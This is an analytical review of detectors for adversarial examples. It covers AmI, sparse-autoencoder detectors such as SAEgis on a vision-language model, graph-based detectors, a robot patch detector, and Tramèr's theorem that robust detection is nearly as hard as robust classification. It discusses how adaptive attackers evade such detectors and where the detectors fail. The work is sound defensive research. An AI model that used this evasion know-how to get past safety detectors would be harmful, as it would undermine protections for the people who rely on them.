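In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) reported that AmI's detection rate fell to 0% on untargeted attacks. Ma and Ye then repeated the original experiments with the published code and data in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*. They could not reproduce the results at the published setting of β = 60, but they matched the original figures by choosing a different β for nearly every test.

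| Attack | Original detection rate | Repeated with β = 60 | β that matches the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 0.97 | 0.19 | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 0.98 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 0.85 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 0.85 | 0.44 | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 0.91 | 0.66 | 12 |
| BIM | 0.90 | 0.61 | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that the high rates in the original paper came from adjusting β. The match with those rates is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because if the detection rate rises steadily as β falls, some value of β will reproduce almost any figure, whatever the original researchers did. The failure at β = 60 matters more, because a deployed detector needs one setting for all attacks and the repeated tests give no false positive rates for the adjusted settings.

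A smaller β makes the second network differ more from the first. The witness neuron whose activation grew by 20% at β = 60 grows by 46% at β = 8 and by 60% at β = 5. If β is too small, the two networks will give different predictions for clean faces as well.

Another experiment by Ma and Ye suggests that this happens. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make 6,705 altered images, then sorted the results by whether the original network was right and by what the strengthened network answered.

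| Original network | Strengthened network | Flagged? | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same answer | no | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Different answer | yes | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Right answer | yes | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | no | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Another wrong answer | yes | 6 | 1,320 |

At β = 60, AmI missed three successful attacks. At β = 5 it flagged all three, which Ma and Ye report as a detection rate of 100%. But it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the original network still classified correctly, or about 92%. A detector that flagged 92% of images at random would have a 78% chance of catching all three missed cases, so the 100% rate is very weak evidence that AmI can distinguish these attacks from clean images at β = 5.

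The 5,385 images are failed attacks, not clean photographs, so 92% is not strictly a false positive rate. Still, a detector that flags nearly every image the network gets right has no practical use. The two columns are also hard to compare because the two runs evidently did not cover the same images. The columns add up to 4,264 and 6,705 images, and the original network's errors rise from 13 to 1,320, although β has no effect on that network.

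An earlier version of the study, *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* by Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), concluded from four flagged images that AmI with β = 5 still works against Carlini's attack. It did not include the counts in the table, which undermine that conclusion. The later version wrongly criticises the original evaluation for testing only adversarial images and overlooking false positives. Tao and colleagues measured false positives on two sets of clean photographs.

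AmI's results also varied with the software. AmI flagged a photograph of one person that VGG-Face mistook for another when run in the framework PyTorch, on both Windows and a Mac, but not when run in Caffe. It flagged two of three successful attacks in PyTorch on Windows, two of four in PyTorch on a Mac and none of four in Caffe on Linux. Ma and Ye suspect that the ready-made VGG-Face models for the two frameworks differ in accuracy, in which case the fault lies partly with the models. The effect of the operating system is even less certain, because the 2023 version reports the same four Caffe results for a Windows machine.

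To settle the dispute, someone would have to fix β in advance and measure detection and false positives on the same software. They would also have to test AmI's premise that meaningful neurons resist the attack, since Xu and colleagues found that attacks disturb these neurons more than others. Both could be right if the witnesses, most of which are in middle layers, still respond to the true face before the attack takes full effect deeper in the network. Measuring how far attacks move the witness neurons compared with other neurons in the same layers would test this explanation.

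### Learned concepts in place of chosen neurons

AmI needs people to choose the relevant features, which is feasible for faces but much harder for photographs of arbitrary objects. In *DNN-GP*, Wang, Hu and colleagues let a separate network learn its own concepts from clean images. For a CIFAR-10 picture, an encoder computes a vector at each position of an 8-by-8 grid and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 512 vectors. Each entry counts as a concept, and a person can work out its meaning afterwards by turning it back into pixels. Entry 498, for example, produces a black background.

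Every picture yields 64 entry numbers and 64 distances that measure how well the entries fit. The detector condenses these into a shorter list and flags pictures whose values are unusual for clean images. The encoder does not use the classifier's activations, so it can detect signs of attack only in the picture itself and cannot show which concepts the classifier used.

Wang and colleagues report that DNN-GP detected between 99.8% and 100% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, with 4% false positives. At a similar false positive rate, MagNet detected only 7% of FGSM images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) describes a later concept-based detector that matched DNN-GP's perfect detection of FGSM on handwritten digits with a budget of 32/256, with a false positive rate of 1.34% rather than 4%.

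The CIFAR-10 results are surprisingly good given how little some attacks changed the concepts. DeepFool altered fewer than two of the 64 entries per picture on average. When Wang and colleagues compared the distribution of the features for clean and DeepFool images, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves was 0.002. If a single score has a gap that small, no threshold on it can make the true positive rate exceed the false positive rate by more than 0.2 percentage points. A combination of many features can do far better than one, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained which patterns separate the images. Repeating the test with clean images processed in the same way as the attacked ones would help check whether the detector responds to that processing.

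DNN-GP also flagged every picture in a collection with added noise, blur or changed brightness, at a false positive rate below 5%. An alarm therefore indicates that a picture differs from the clean training images, but not necessarily that someone attacked it.

### Following an attack through the network by eye

*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presents AEVis, an interactive tool for tracing the effect of an attack through the network. AEVis extracts the "datapath" of a prediction, which consists of the neurons that matter most for it and the connections between them. It uses gradients as well as activations to choose the neurons, because activation alone is a poor guide to importance. In a picture of a sheepdog with a ball, for example, one of the most active neurons responded to the ball, which had no bearing on the answer "sheepdog".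 AEVis displays the datapath as a diagram of layers, from which the analyst can zoom in to feature maps and single activations.

Two specialists in adversarial attacks used AEVis, which both had helped design. One examined a picture of a panda that a ResNet-101 labelled as a guenon monkey after an attack. He added ten more panda pictures with the same error and compared all eleven with their clean originals. The activations of the two groups were almost identical through the early layers, then diverged sharply at one layer. The feature map that differed most in that layer normally responded to black patches like a panda's ear. In the next layer, a feature map for panda faces had also stopped responding.

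This explained the missing panda but not the monkey. The specialist found that a feature map for monkey faces responded to the top right corner of the picture, where a dark strip ran between two bright ones, a pattern similar to that of guenon faces. In another case, the network classified a cannon as a "racket" because it no longer responded to the cannon's wheel and did respond to shapes like the head and throat of a racket.

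The second specialist ran the same adversarial panda image through a VGG-16 network, which labelled it a beagle. This time he found no obvious layer at which the panda began to resemble beagles, so he chose one from experience. A feature map that normally responded to a beagle's black nose was responding to the panda's black ear.

These explanations are plausible, but plausible explanations are easy to find with this kind of search. One of the hundreds of feature maps must have the largest difference, and the analyst can usually see some resemblance between its typical images and the picture. Switching off the "monkey face" feature map and checking whether the label changed would be a much stronger test. The specialists also worked from clean originals or from pictures they already knew to be attacked, so the cases show how an analyst might explain an attack but not how they might detect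 one.

### Neurons that change their role

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by how much an attack affects them. One ranking uses each neuron's contribution to a class's score, which is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class. In the other, the top neurons are those that respond to the parts of the image where the attack does most damage. For each neuron, the tool shows the region of the image that activates it before and after the attack.

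The most informative case used CIFAR-10 images of planes and cars, attacked with PGD at a budget of 8/255. On clean images, neuron 476 of a ResNet-18 responded to the wheels of planes and neuron 214 to the wheels of cars. When an attack made the network classify a plane as a car, neuron 476 stopped responding and neuron 214 responded to the plane's wheels. When an attack made it classify a car as a plane, the roles reversed. The network still responded to the wheels, but through the neuron that counts in favour of the wrong class, so checking only whether a wheel neuron was active would not reveal the attack.

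Neuron 403 makes the problem for detection even clearer, because it responded to the same feature in attacked cats as in clean dogs. It responded to the face in clean cats and in dogs that an attack had caused the network to classify as cats, and to the feet in clean dogs and in cats misclassified as dogs. Its role, much like that of the "bird head" neuron, depended on the network's answer and not on the real animal.

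Li and colleagues found similar patterns in photographs of places. When an attack made the network classify a boxing ring as a "martial arts gym", a neuron that responded to the ropes became less active and another that responded to the people in the ring became more active. They selected these cases from the images and neurons with the largest changes, so the cases do not show how common such patterns are.

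### Whether analysts judge better with these tools

Li and colleagues showed their tool to two researchers who specialise in adversarial attacks and had no part in the paper. In sessions of about 90 minutes, they guided each researcher through the cases they had already analysed and asked for comments. Both researchers liked the tool. One said it made him want to retrain the network with the wheels hidden, to force the network to learn other features of cars. The other suggested testing the wheel explanation directly by pasting a car's wheels into a picture of a plane and seeing how the network responded.

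Nobody measured whether the researchers found causes faster or more accurately with the tool than without it, and they had little chance to reach different conclusions because they were guided through finished cases. Li and colleagues say they want to recruit more users with different levels of expertise. Liu and colleagues also give no times or error rates for AEVis, although one of the two specialists in their evaluation said that it helped him find causes "quickly and effectively". Wang and colleagues interpret DNN-GP's patterns themselves, noting, for example, that attacks on a gender classifier often resemble make-up. They measure the detector's accuracy, but not the accuracy of people who use it.

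A suitable experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give analysts a mixture of clean and attacked images without the originals, let half the analysts use the tool, and compare how many clean and attacked images each group classifies correctly. The clean images should include some that the network misclassifies, because an analyst can find a neuron that seems to explain almost any wrong answer.

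## Recent experiments with sparse features and activation graphs

One neuron that Li and colleagues examined responded to faces in some pictures and feet in others. Such neurons are hard to use as evidence of an attack, because an analyst can't tell from the activation alone what the network has detected. A likely reason for these mixed responses is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) calls this superposition, in which a layer of n dimensions may represent many more than n features, each as a direction that can involve several neurons.

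Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent wheels, fur and feathers. It could use the activations (1, 0) for wheels, (0, 1) for fur and (0.7, 0.7) for feathers. The first neuron then responds to both wheels and feathers.

### From neurons to sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns such directions from a large collection of activations. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms in hazard detection on construction sites, gives the calculation for a common version:

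z = TopK(W₁(h − b₁) + b₂),  ĥ = W₂z + b₁

Here h is the list of activations, and z holds a strength for every learned feature. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to bring the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. In the two-neuron example with k = 1, the activations (0.7, 0.7) are encoded as "feathers" only. This can be wrong, because a picture with faint wheels and faint fur could produce the same activations.

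*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that attacks exploit the overlap between features that a network packs into the same dimensions. An attacker can activate a network's feature for feathers by adding small amounts of several unrelated features whose directions overlap with it, which would also explain why the changes look like noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability to attack and an estimate of how many features a network packs into each dimension. This correlation doesn't establish that the packing causes the vulnerability. If the argument is right, attacked images should activate unusual combinations of features.

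In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) rewrote 768 activations of CLIP's image network as combinations of 49,152 features. They compared the pictures that most strongly activated the original neurons with those that most strongly activated selected features. The neurons responded to mixtures of subjects, while each selected feature captured one property, such as blond hair or a watery background.

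### How SAEgis counts suspicious features

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* introduces SAEgis, which uses sparse features to detect adversarial attacks on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. The model divides an image into patches and represents them as vectors, called image tokens. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders at nine places in the model. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, and at most 64 of them can be active for any one token.

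To find the features that respond to attacks, they ran 800 clean and 100 attacked images through the model. Each feature i received a score for each image x:

scoreᵢ(x) = (highest activation of i on any token) · log(1 + number of tokens where i is active)

A feature with an activation of 3 on a single token scores 2.1, and one with an activation of 1 on 100 tokens scores 4.6. Without the logarithm, the scores would be 3 and 100, and features active on many tokens would crowd out those active on only a few. A feature's attack score is its average score on attacked images minus its average on clean images. SAEgis keeps the 256 features with the highest attack scores.

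For a new image, SAEgis counts how many of these 256 features are active on each token and averages the counts. For 256 randomly chosen features, the expected average is at most 0.5. SAEgis flags the image if its average exceeds a threshold that only 2% of a separate set of 100 clean images exceed, so the two or three clean images with the highest averages determine the threshold. SAEgis needs attacked images to choose the features, but not to set the threshold. With only ten attacked images, it still reached an F1 of about 80% in one transfer test.

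F1 combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, another name for the true positive rate:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The tests used three attacks, SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which produce images meant to mislead models the attacker cannot inspect. The images came from two collections of everyday pictures, NIPS17 and LLaVA, and one of medical pictures.

### Testing on a different dataset

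The researchers compared SAEgis with two other detectors. One, which they call the dense baseline, averages the model's activations for clean images and for attacked images, then checks which average a new image's activations resemble more. Comparing SAEgis with this baseline shows whether sparse features improve detection over using the activations directly.

The other is *PIP*, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) based on attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens. They ask the model an irrelevant question about each image, such as "Is there a clock?", and record how much attention the first word of the answer gives to each of 32 image tokens in each of 32 layers. A linear classifier then uses these 1,024 numbers to label the image as clean or adversarial.

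The table shows averages over all attacks. SAEgis and the dense baseline each combine three layers. Every test had 100 clean and 100 attacked images, so precision and recall determine the share of clean images flagged.

| Detector | F1, same dataset | F1, different dataset | Attacks caught, different dataset | Clean images flagged, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis | 97.3 | 94.4 | 96% | 8% |
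| Dense baseline | 98.0 | 82.2 | almost 100% | 47% |
| PIP | 95.0 | 79.4 | 70% | 2% |

The dense baseline was slightly better on familiar images, so sparse features aren't necessary for detecting these attacks. But on a new dataset, the baseline flagged nearly half of all clean images. SAEgis flagged far fewer, though its false positive rate was still about four times the intended 2%, and in the worst case it flagged 22 of 100 clean images. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, only about 1% of the images SAEgis flagged would be adversarial, based on its average rates.

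Part of SAEgis's advantage may come from the setup. The researchers chose the three layers and the number of features by testing SAEgis with FOA-Attack on a transfer from NIPS17 to medical images, which is also one of the reported tests. They then used the same layers for the dense baseline, which might have done better with others. The dense baseline failed by raising false alarms, not by missing attacks. Its scores may still have ranked attacked images above clean ones, which ROC curves would show. If so, a new threshold would fix much of the problem.

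PIP's precision and recall imply exactly two false alarms per 100 clean images in all 27 tests, whatever the dataset. A threshold carried over from other images would be unlikely to give the same rate every time. The threshold may have been set on the clean test images themselves, in which case PIP's F1 scores would not be comparable with those of SAEgis.

In the original experiments, PIP's false positive rate did change with the dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 5,000 clean COCO photographs and versions of them attacked with PGD at a budget of 8/255. On other COCO photographs, it caught 96.5% of attacks and flagged 1% of clean images. On ImageNet, it caught 93.8% of attacks and flagged 10% of clean images. Flagging an image only when each of three irrelevant questions raised an alarm reduced the ImageNet rates to 90.3% and 5.7%.

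Zhang and colleagues also report a 10% false positive rate on COCO against a second attack, which they attribute to the change of attack. This explanation can't be right, because a fixed detector classifies the same clean images the same way regardless of the attack. The COCO results for the second attack are identical to the ImageNet ones, so they may be a copying error. PIP had a clearer problem with weak attacks, detecting only 38% of adversarial images at a budget of 2/255.

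### Testing on a different attack

Changing the attack caused a different failure, low recall. The researchers chose SAEgis's features using SSA-CWA and tested them on M-Attack, with NIPS17 images both times. With a single layer, where the model passes visual information to its language part, recall fell to 35%, and on medical images it fell to 30%. The dense baseline did worse at the same layer, with 4% recall on NIPS17.

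An early layer of the vision network was much more reliable, with a recall of 91% on NIPS17. The researchers suggest that attacks disturb fine textures and edges in similar ways but shift the overall content of an image in different ways. Consistent with this, the features they selected for different attacks overlapped less in deeper layers. Combining three layers raised SAEgis's recall to 99%, but the dense baseline reached 100% with the same layers. Sparse features therefore gave no advantage when the attack changed, although they did when the images changed.

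Counting activated features worked poorly in three tests. When the researchers chose features with SSA-CWA on everyday pictures, clean medical pictures activated unusually many of them, and SAEgis wrongly flagged 41 of 100. When they used M-Attack with the same two datasets, the medical pictures activated unusually few, so the threshold was too high and SAEgis missed 34% of attacks. Setting the threshold on clean medical pictures would help in both cases, but not in the NIPS17 test with 35% recall, where the counts for clean and attacked images overlapped.

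### Whether the selected features mean anything

SAEgis is based on the idea that an autoencoder learns the patterns of clean images and that attacked images deviate from them. The researchers tested whether higher reconstruction error could reveal attacks, but the autoencoder reconstructed attacked images about as accurately as clean ones, using a different selection of features.

The evidence shows that the selected features help sort images, but not that they have a human meaning. Many of the same features were selected for all three datasets, so the selection is unlikely to be accidental. But nobody has described what they respond to, and recall was stable only with at least 128 of them. The selection method would also produce a top 256 for any two groups of images, such as sharp and compressed photographs. The tests included no harmlessly altered images, so it is unclear whether SAEgis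 detects attacks or just unusual texture.

Joseph and colleagues provide a better example of meaningful features, with a much more visible attack. Writing the word "tiger" across a picture can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. They selected 495 of the 49,152 features by comparing average activations with and without such writing, then adding features with similar directions. Switching these off raised CLIP's accuracy on pictures with misleading text from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79% on three test sets, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points.

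This intervention shows that the features affect the answer, which a difference in averages can't show. It doesn't make them a good detector, because features that respond to writing would also respond to an ordinary shop sign. A similar experiment with SAEgis would switch off its 256 features and check whether the model describes the original scene again.

### From relevance graphs to activation graphs

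SAEgis treats each layer separately, so it doesn't use the connections between layers. Other detectors represent the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges.

Earlier versions used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score backwards through the network. In its simplest form, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two inputs contribute 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (2023) keeps the edges with the highest relevance and computes statistics of the resulting graph. CIGA, a 2024 detector, also uses relevance to select the neurons that matter for clean images. It then trains classifiers on clean images alone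 and flags unusual inputs as suspicious.

In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) objected that this leaves out low-relevance neurons whose behaviour may still change under attack. Their graphs include every active neuron, and a classifier trained on them distinguished clean from attacked inputs with 99% accuracy. Detection was a step towards their main aim of repairing the network by moving the activations of selected neurons towards values typical of clean inputs.

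On handwritten digits, this repair raised accuracy under an FGSM attack from 6% to 73% and hardly affected clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 3% to 63%, although the researchers needed a separate detector to decide when to apply it. The recovery is good evidence that the disturbed neurons contribute to the wrong answers. Repairing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much the selection matters.

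### NeuroTrace

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns these graphs into a dedicated detector. For a convolutional network, each node is a feature map, described by its average activation, its overall size and how much of it is inactive. The graph leaves out nodes whose activation is below a threshold. An edge connects two nodes if one feeds into the other, and its value comes from the network's weights. A graph neural network repeatedly combines information from neighbouring nodes, then averages over all nodes to give the probability of an attack.

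The weights are the same for every image, so the graph can't add any evidence to what is already in the activations. The same is true of Fidel and colleagues' SHAP signatures. Training a classifier on the node values alone would show whether the edges help, but the researchers leave this comparison to future work.

They tested the detector on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The six attacks were FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD, Square, SPSA and SIT. SPSA estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and SIT creates images meant to transfer between networks. The second column of the table shows results for detectors trained and tested on the same attack, with 200 clean and 200 attacked test images. The last two columns give the detection rates in the comparison with CIGA.

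| Attack | NeuroTrace, caught at a 1% false positive rate | CIGA | NeuroTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| PGD | 90.5% | 90.1% | 99.8% |
| Auto-PGD | 89% | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| Square | 98% | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| SPSA | 97% | 93.6% | 98.9% |
| SIT | 99% | 95.6% | 98.3% |

The comparison with CIGA favours NeuroTrace, which learns from both clean and attacked images, while CIGA learns only from clean ones. NeuroTrace's figures for FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD are the same as the accuracy of a detector trained on all six attacks. The comparison gives no false positive rates, and without them a difference of a few percentage points means little.

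The attacks were also unusually strong, with changes of up to 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255. On a scale from 0 to 255, an attacker could change a value of 120 to anything from 44 to 196. The researchers describe this as a stress test, but larger changes should be easier to detect. PIP's recall, for example, fell from 98.5% to 38% when the limit shrank from 16/255 to 2/255. Results at 8/255 would show whether NeuroTrace has the same weakness.

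In the transfer tests, the detector was trained on attacks that use the network's gradients and tested on attacks that don't, then the reverse. Accuracy was between 96.67% and 100%. These results are promising, but the percentages suggest a very small test set. A recall of 93.33% is 28 out of 30, an accuracy of 98.33% is 59 out of 60, and the other figures also fit 30 clean and 30 attacked images. With so few clean images, a detector could raise no false alarms in the test and still have an actual false positive rate of almost 10%.

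Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues state in one place that extracting a graph from the ResNet-20 takes 15 to 25 milliseconds, but their table of measurements lists 16 to 21 seconds, about a thousand times longer. Elsewhere they mention tens of seconds and recommend the method for offline analysis, which suggests that the table is right. At that speed, a computer could process only about 170 to 225 small images an hour. Each graph also takes up 5.3 megabytes, about 1,700 times as much as the uncompressed image. The researchers did not test attacks designed to evade the detector.

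### Moving a detector to another network

NeuroTrace's graph follows the structure of one particular network, and PIP needs a new classifier for every model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed GraphRectify so that a detector can survive the replacement of the network it protects. Its graph has only four nodes, one for each of four stages of the network. Each node is a vector of 128 numbers computed from that stage's feature maps. The weight of the edge from node i to node j depends on how similar their vectors v are:

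Aᵢⱼ = (max(0, cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) + [i = j]) / (sum of the same expression over all nodes j)

The term [i = j] is 1 for a node's connection to itself and 0 otherwise. If a node has a similarity of 0.5 to two others and 0 to the last, its connection to itself has a weight of 2/3 and its connections to the two similar nodes have a weight of 1/6 each. Unlike the edges in NeuroTrace, these weights change from image to image.

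When a new network replaces the old one, GraphRectify keeps the part of the detector that reads the graph. It learns how to compute the new nodes and how to correct them with the help of the old network's nodes for the same image:

corrected node = new node + 0.1 · tanh(R(new node, old node))

R is a small trained network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can change each of the 128 numbers by at most 0.1.

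Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three changes of network on three datasets of small images, using attacks designed to mislead both the classifier and the detector. The table gives the average AUC.

| Detector on the new network | AUC |
|---|---|
| Old detector reused without adaptation | 0.299 |
| New detector trained from scratch | 0.840 |
| GraphRectify without the old network's nodes | 0.819 |
| GraphRectify | 0.877 |

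The reused detector usually gave clean images higher scores than attacked ones. GraphRectify outperformed a new detector by 0.037 and did better with all three random seeds. With only 1% of the training data, however, the new detector was better, at 0.789 against 0.764. GraphRectify's accuracy was 70.8% at its fixed threshold. If there were equal numbers of clean and attacked images, this means its true positive rate was only about 42 percentage points above its false positive rate.

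The gain may not come from reusing the old detector. Without the old network's nodes, GraphRectify did worse than a detector trained from scratch, so the benefit depends on running both networks on every image. The old network may respond differently to an image altered to mislead the new one. A fairer comparison would give the newly trained detector access to both networks.

The attack may also have been weaker than it seems. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the old network's nodes as detached, meaning gradients do not pass through them. If the nodes were also detached during the attack, the attacker could not take the old network into account, and 0.877 would be too favourable.

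### Patches against robot-control models

An attack on a robot can last for many video frames, so a detector has to recognise when it starts and stops. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki et al., 2026) studied two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. During simulated tasks, an adversarial patch appeared in the camera image for ten frames at a time. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from clean runs and selected the feature whose activation most consistently rose and fell with the patch.

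Horiba and colleagues detect the patch with a linear classifier that uses all 2,048 averaged activations of an earlier layer, not with the sparse feature. They reduce that feature only when the classifier flags a patch. In the main tests, on the model π0.5, the classifier detected 82% to 85% of the frames with a patch, with false positive rates of 0.4% to 0.7%.

In a control experiment, the classifier flagged only 6% of frames with a plain white patch and 2% of those with a plain black one, so it doesn't respond to every foreign object. But it flagged every frame with a patch of random noise not designed to mislead the robot. This suggests it had learned to respond to texture that the adversarial patch shares with noise. Such false alarms may be acceptable for a robot, but they mean that a flag isn't specific evidence of an attack.

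Suppressing the sparse feature during alarms helped only a little. When the patch appeared ten times per run, the share of tasks that π0.5 completed rose from 26.0% to 32.4%. When it appeared three times, the share rose from 46.8% to 49.2%, which could be chance in 500 runs. With perfect knowledge of when the patch was visible, the shares were 29.2% and 52.2%, so detection errors were not the main limit. When the patch stayed in view for the whole run, the intervention reduced the share from 12.4% to 9.0%.

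## Theory and tests of detection when the attacker knows the detector

A detection rate measured against a fixed attack describes only the images that attack produced. Suppose a million altered versions of a photograph stay within the perturbation budget and fool the classifier, and a detector flags all but ten of them. An attack that ignores the detector will almost certainly produce a flagged version, but an attacker who knows the detector can search for the other ten and needs to find only one.

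Large re-evaluations suggest that attackers can usually find such exceptions. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they examined. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they tested in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. AmI's detection rate likewise fell to 0% in Carlini's test. These failures don't rule out a better detector, but a theorem shows how much a robust one would have to achieve.

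### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that anyone with a detector that withstands every attack of a given size can build a classifier that withstands every attack of half that size. The theorem treats the original classifier and its detector as one system, which either names a class or rejects the image. The system is robust on a clean image at distance ε if it classifies that image correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version within ε. Its robust accuracy is the share of clean images on which it is robust. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a system can't score well by rejecting everything.

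The new classifier never rejects an image. It works as follows:

1. Run the original system. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and return the class of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

For example, suppose each image is a single number, with a clean cat at 0 and a clean dog at 10. The system answers "cat" from −1 to 1 and "dog" from 9 to 11, and rejects everything else. It is robust at a distance of 8, because an attacker must move either clean image by 9 to get a wrong answer accepted. The new classifier therefore searches up to 4 in each direction.

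| Attacker moves the cat to | Original system | Range searched | Accepted images in that range | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | cat | none | – | cat |
| 3 | rejects | −1 to 7 | −1 to 1, all "cat" | cat |
| 4 | rejects | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1, all "cat" | cat |
| 5.5 | rejects | 1.5 to 9.5 | 9 to 9.5, all "dog" | dog |

The answer is wrong only at 5.5, which is beyond the guaranteed distance of 4. A wider search would not help, because with a radius of 8 the classifier would find both cats and dogs around the point 4 and could not choose between them.

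The general proof needs only the triangle inequality. If x is the clean image, x̂ the altered one and x′ an accepted image found by the search, then

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The original system is robust at ε, so it must label x′ correctly. The search always finds an image the system accepts, because the system accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. So if the new classifier makes a mistake on an attacked image, the original system must have failed on some input within ε of the clean image.

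Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The conversion also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be made into a detector that rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some other image within ε/2. Suppose an altered image at distance ε from the clean original gets past this detector with a wrong label. The classifier must then give the same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of the altered one, including the image halfway back to the original. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of the original, so the robust classifier must label it correctly, which is a contradiction. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from computing time and a factor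 of two in the distance.

Some known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors for the same reason. For certain tasks, any classifier that is accurate on clean images must do badly against attacks of size ε, however long it computes. A detector for such a task must then do badly against attacks of size 2ε. (The published paper has ε/2 at this point, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

### Checking published detection rates

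Because of this theorem, one can convert a claim about detection into a claim about classification and compare it with the best known classifiers. Where a paper reports true and false positive rates, a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy is

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − FPR − (1 − TPR) − error rate on clean images

For example, Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector with a false positive rate of 20%. It missed 19% of attacks, and the classifier misclassified 5% of clean images. Together, these rates amount to a claim of at least 56% robust accuracy. The claimed accuracy may be higher, because the formula counts a clean image twice if the classifier gets it wrong and the detector flags it. An AUC alone is not enough for this calculation.

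Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, including others by Miller and colleagues and by Hendrycks and Gimpel. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table shows eight of the 14. Attack sizes in fractions of 255 limit the change to each pixel value, and the others are Euclidean lengths of the change to the whole image.

| Detector | Data | Attack size | Claimed robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half that size |
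|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Handwritten digits | length 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density with dropout | CIFAR-10 | length 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | length 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | length 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | length 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
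| Masking by attribution | ImageNet | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Miller and colleagues' result, if robust, means 75% detection of changes of length 2.9, equivalent to altering every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 13/255. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a length of 1.45, where the best classifier reached only 30%. Either Miller and colleagues had made an unrecognized breakthrough in classification, or some attack would get past their detector far more often than their tests suggested. Tramèr considers the second explanation more likely, since many of these detectors apply simple statistical tests to a network's features and similarly simple ideas have failed to produce robust classifiers.

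The detection rates may still be correct for the attacks in the original tests. Most of these studies used fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. The comparison therefore makes it implausible that a detector would keep the same rate against every attack of the same size, but it doesn't refute a claim that the detector catches ordinary PGD images.

Even an adaptive test can be too weak. Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on handwritten digits, using adaptive attacks with perturbations of length up to 8.9, much more than the average distance between one digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could flag without also rejecting clean images. Yet the published rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 74%, so the attack must have missed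 an easy solution.

### Comparison with classifiers as of 2026

Classifiers have improved since Tramèr's comparison, but not enough to make all of these claims plausible. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the models on RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers tested with AutoAttack. The highest robust accuracy was 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

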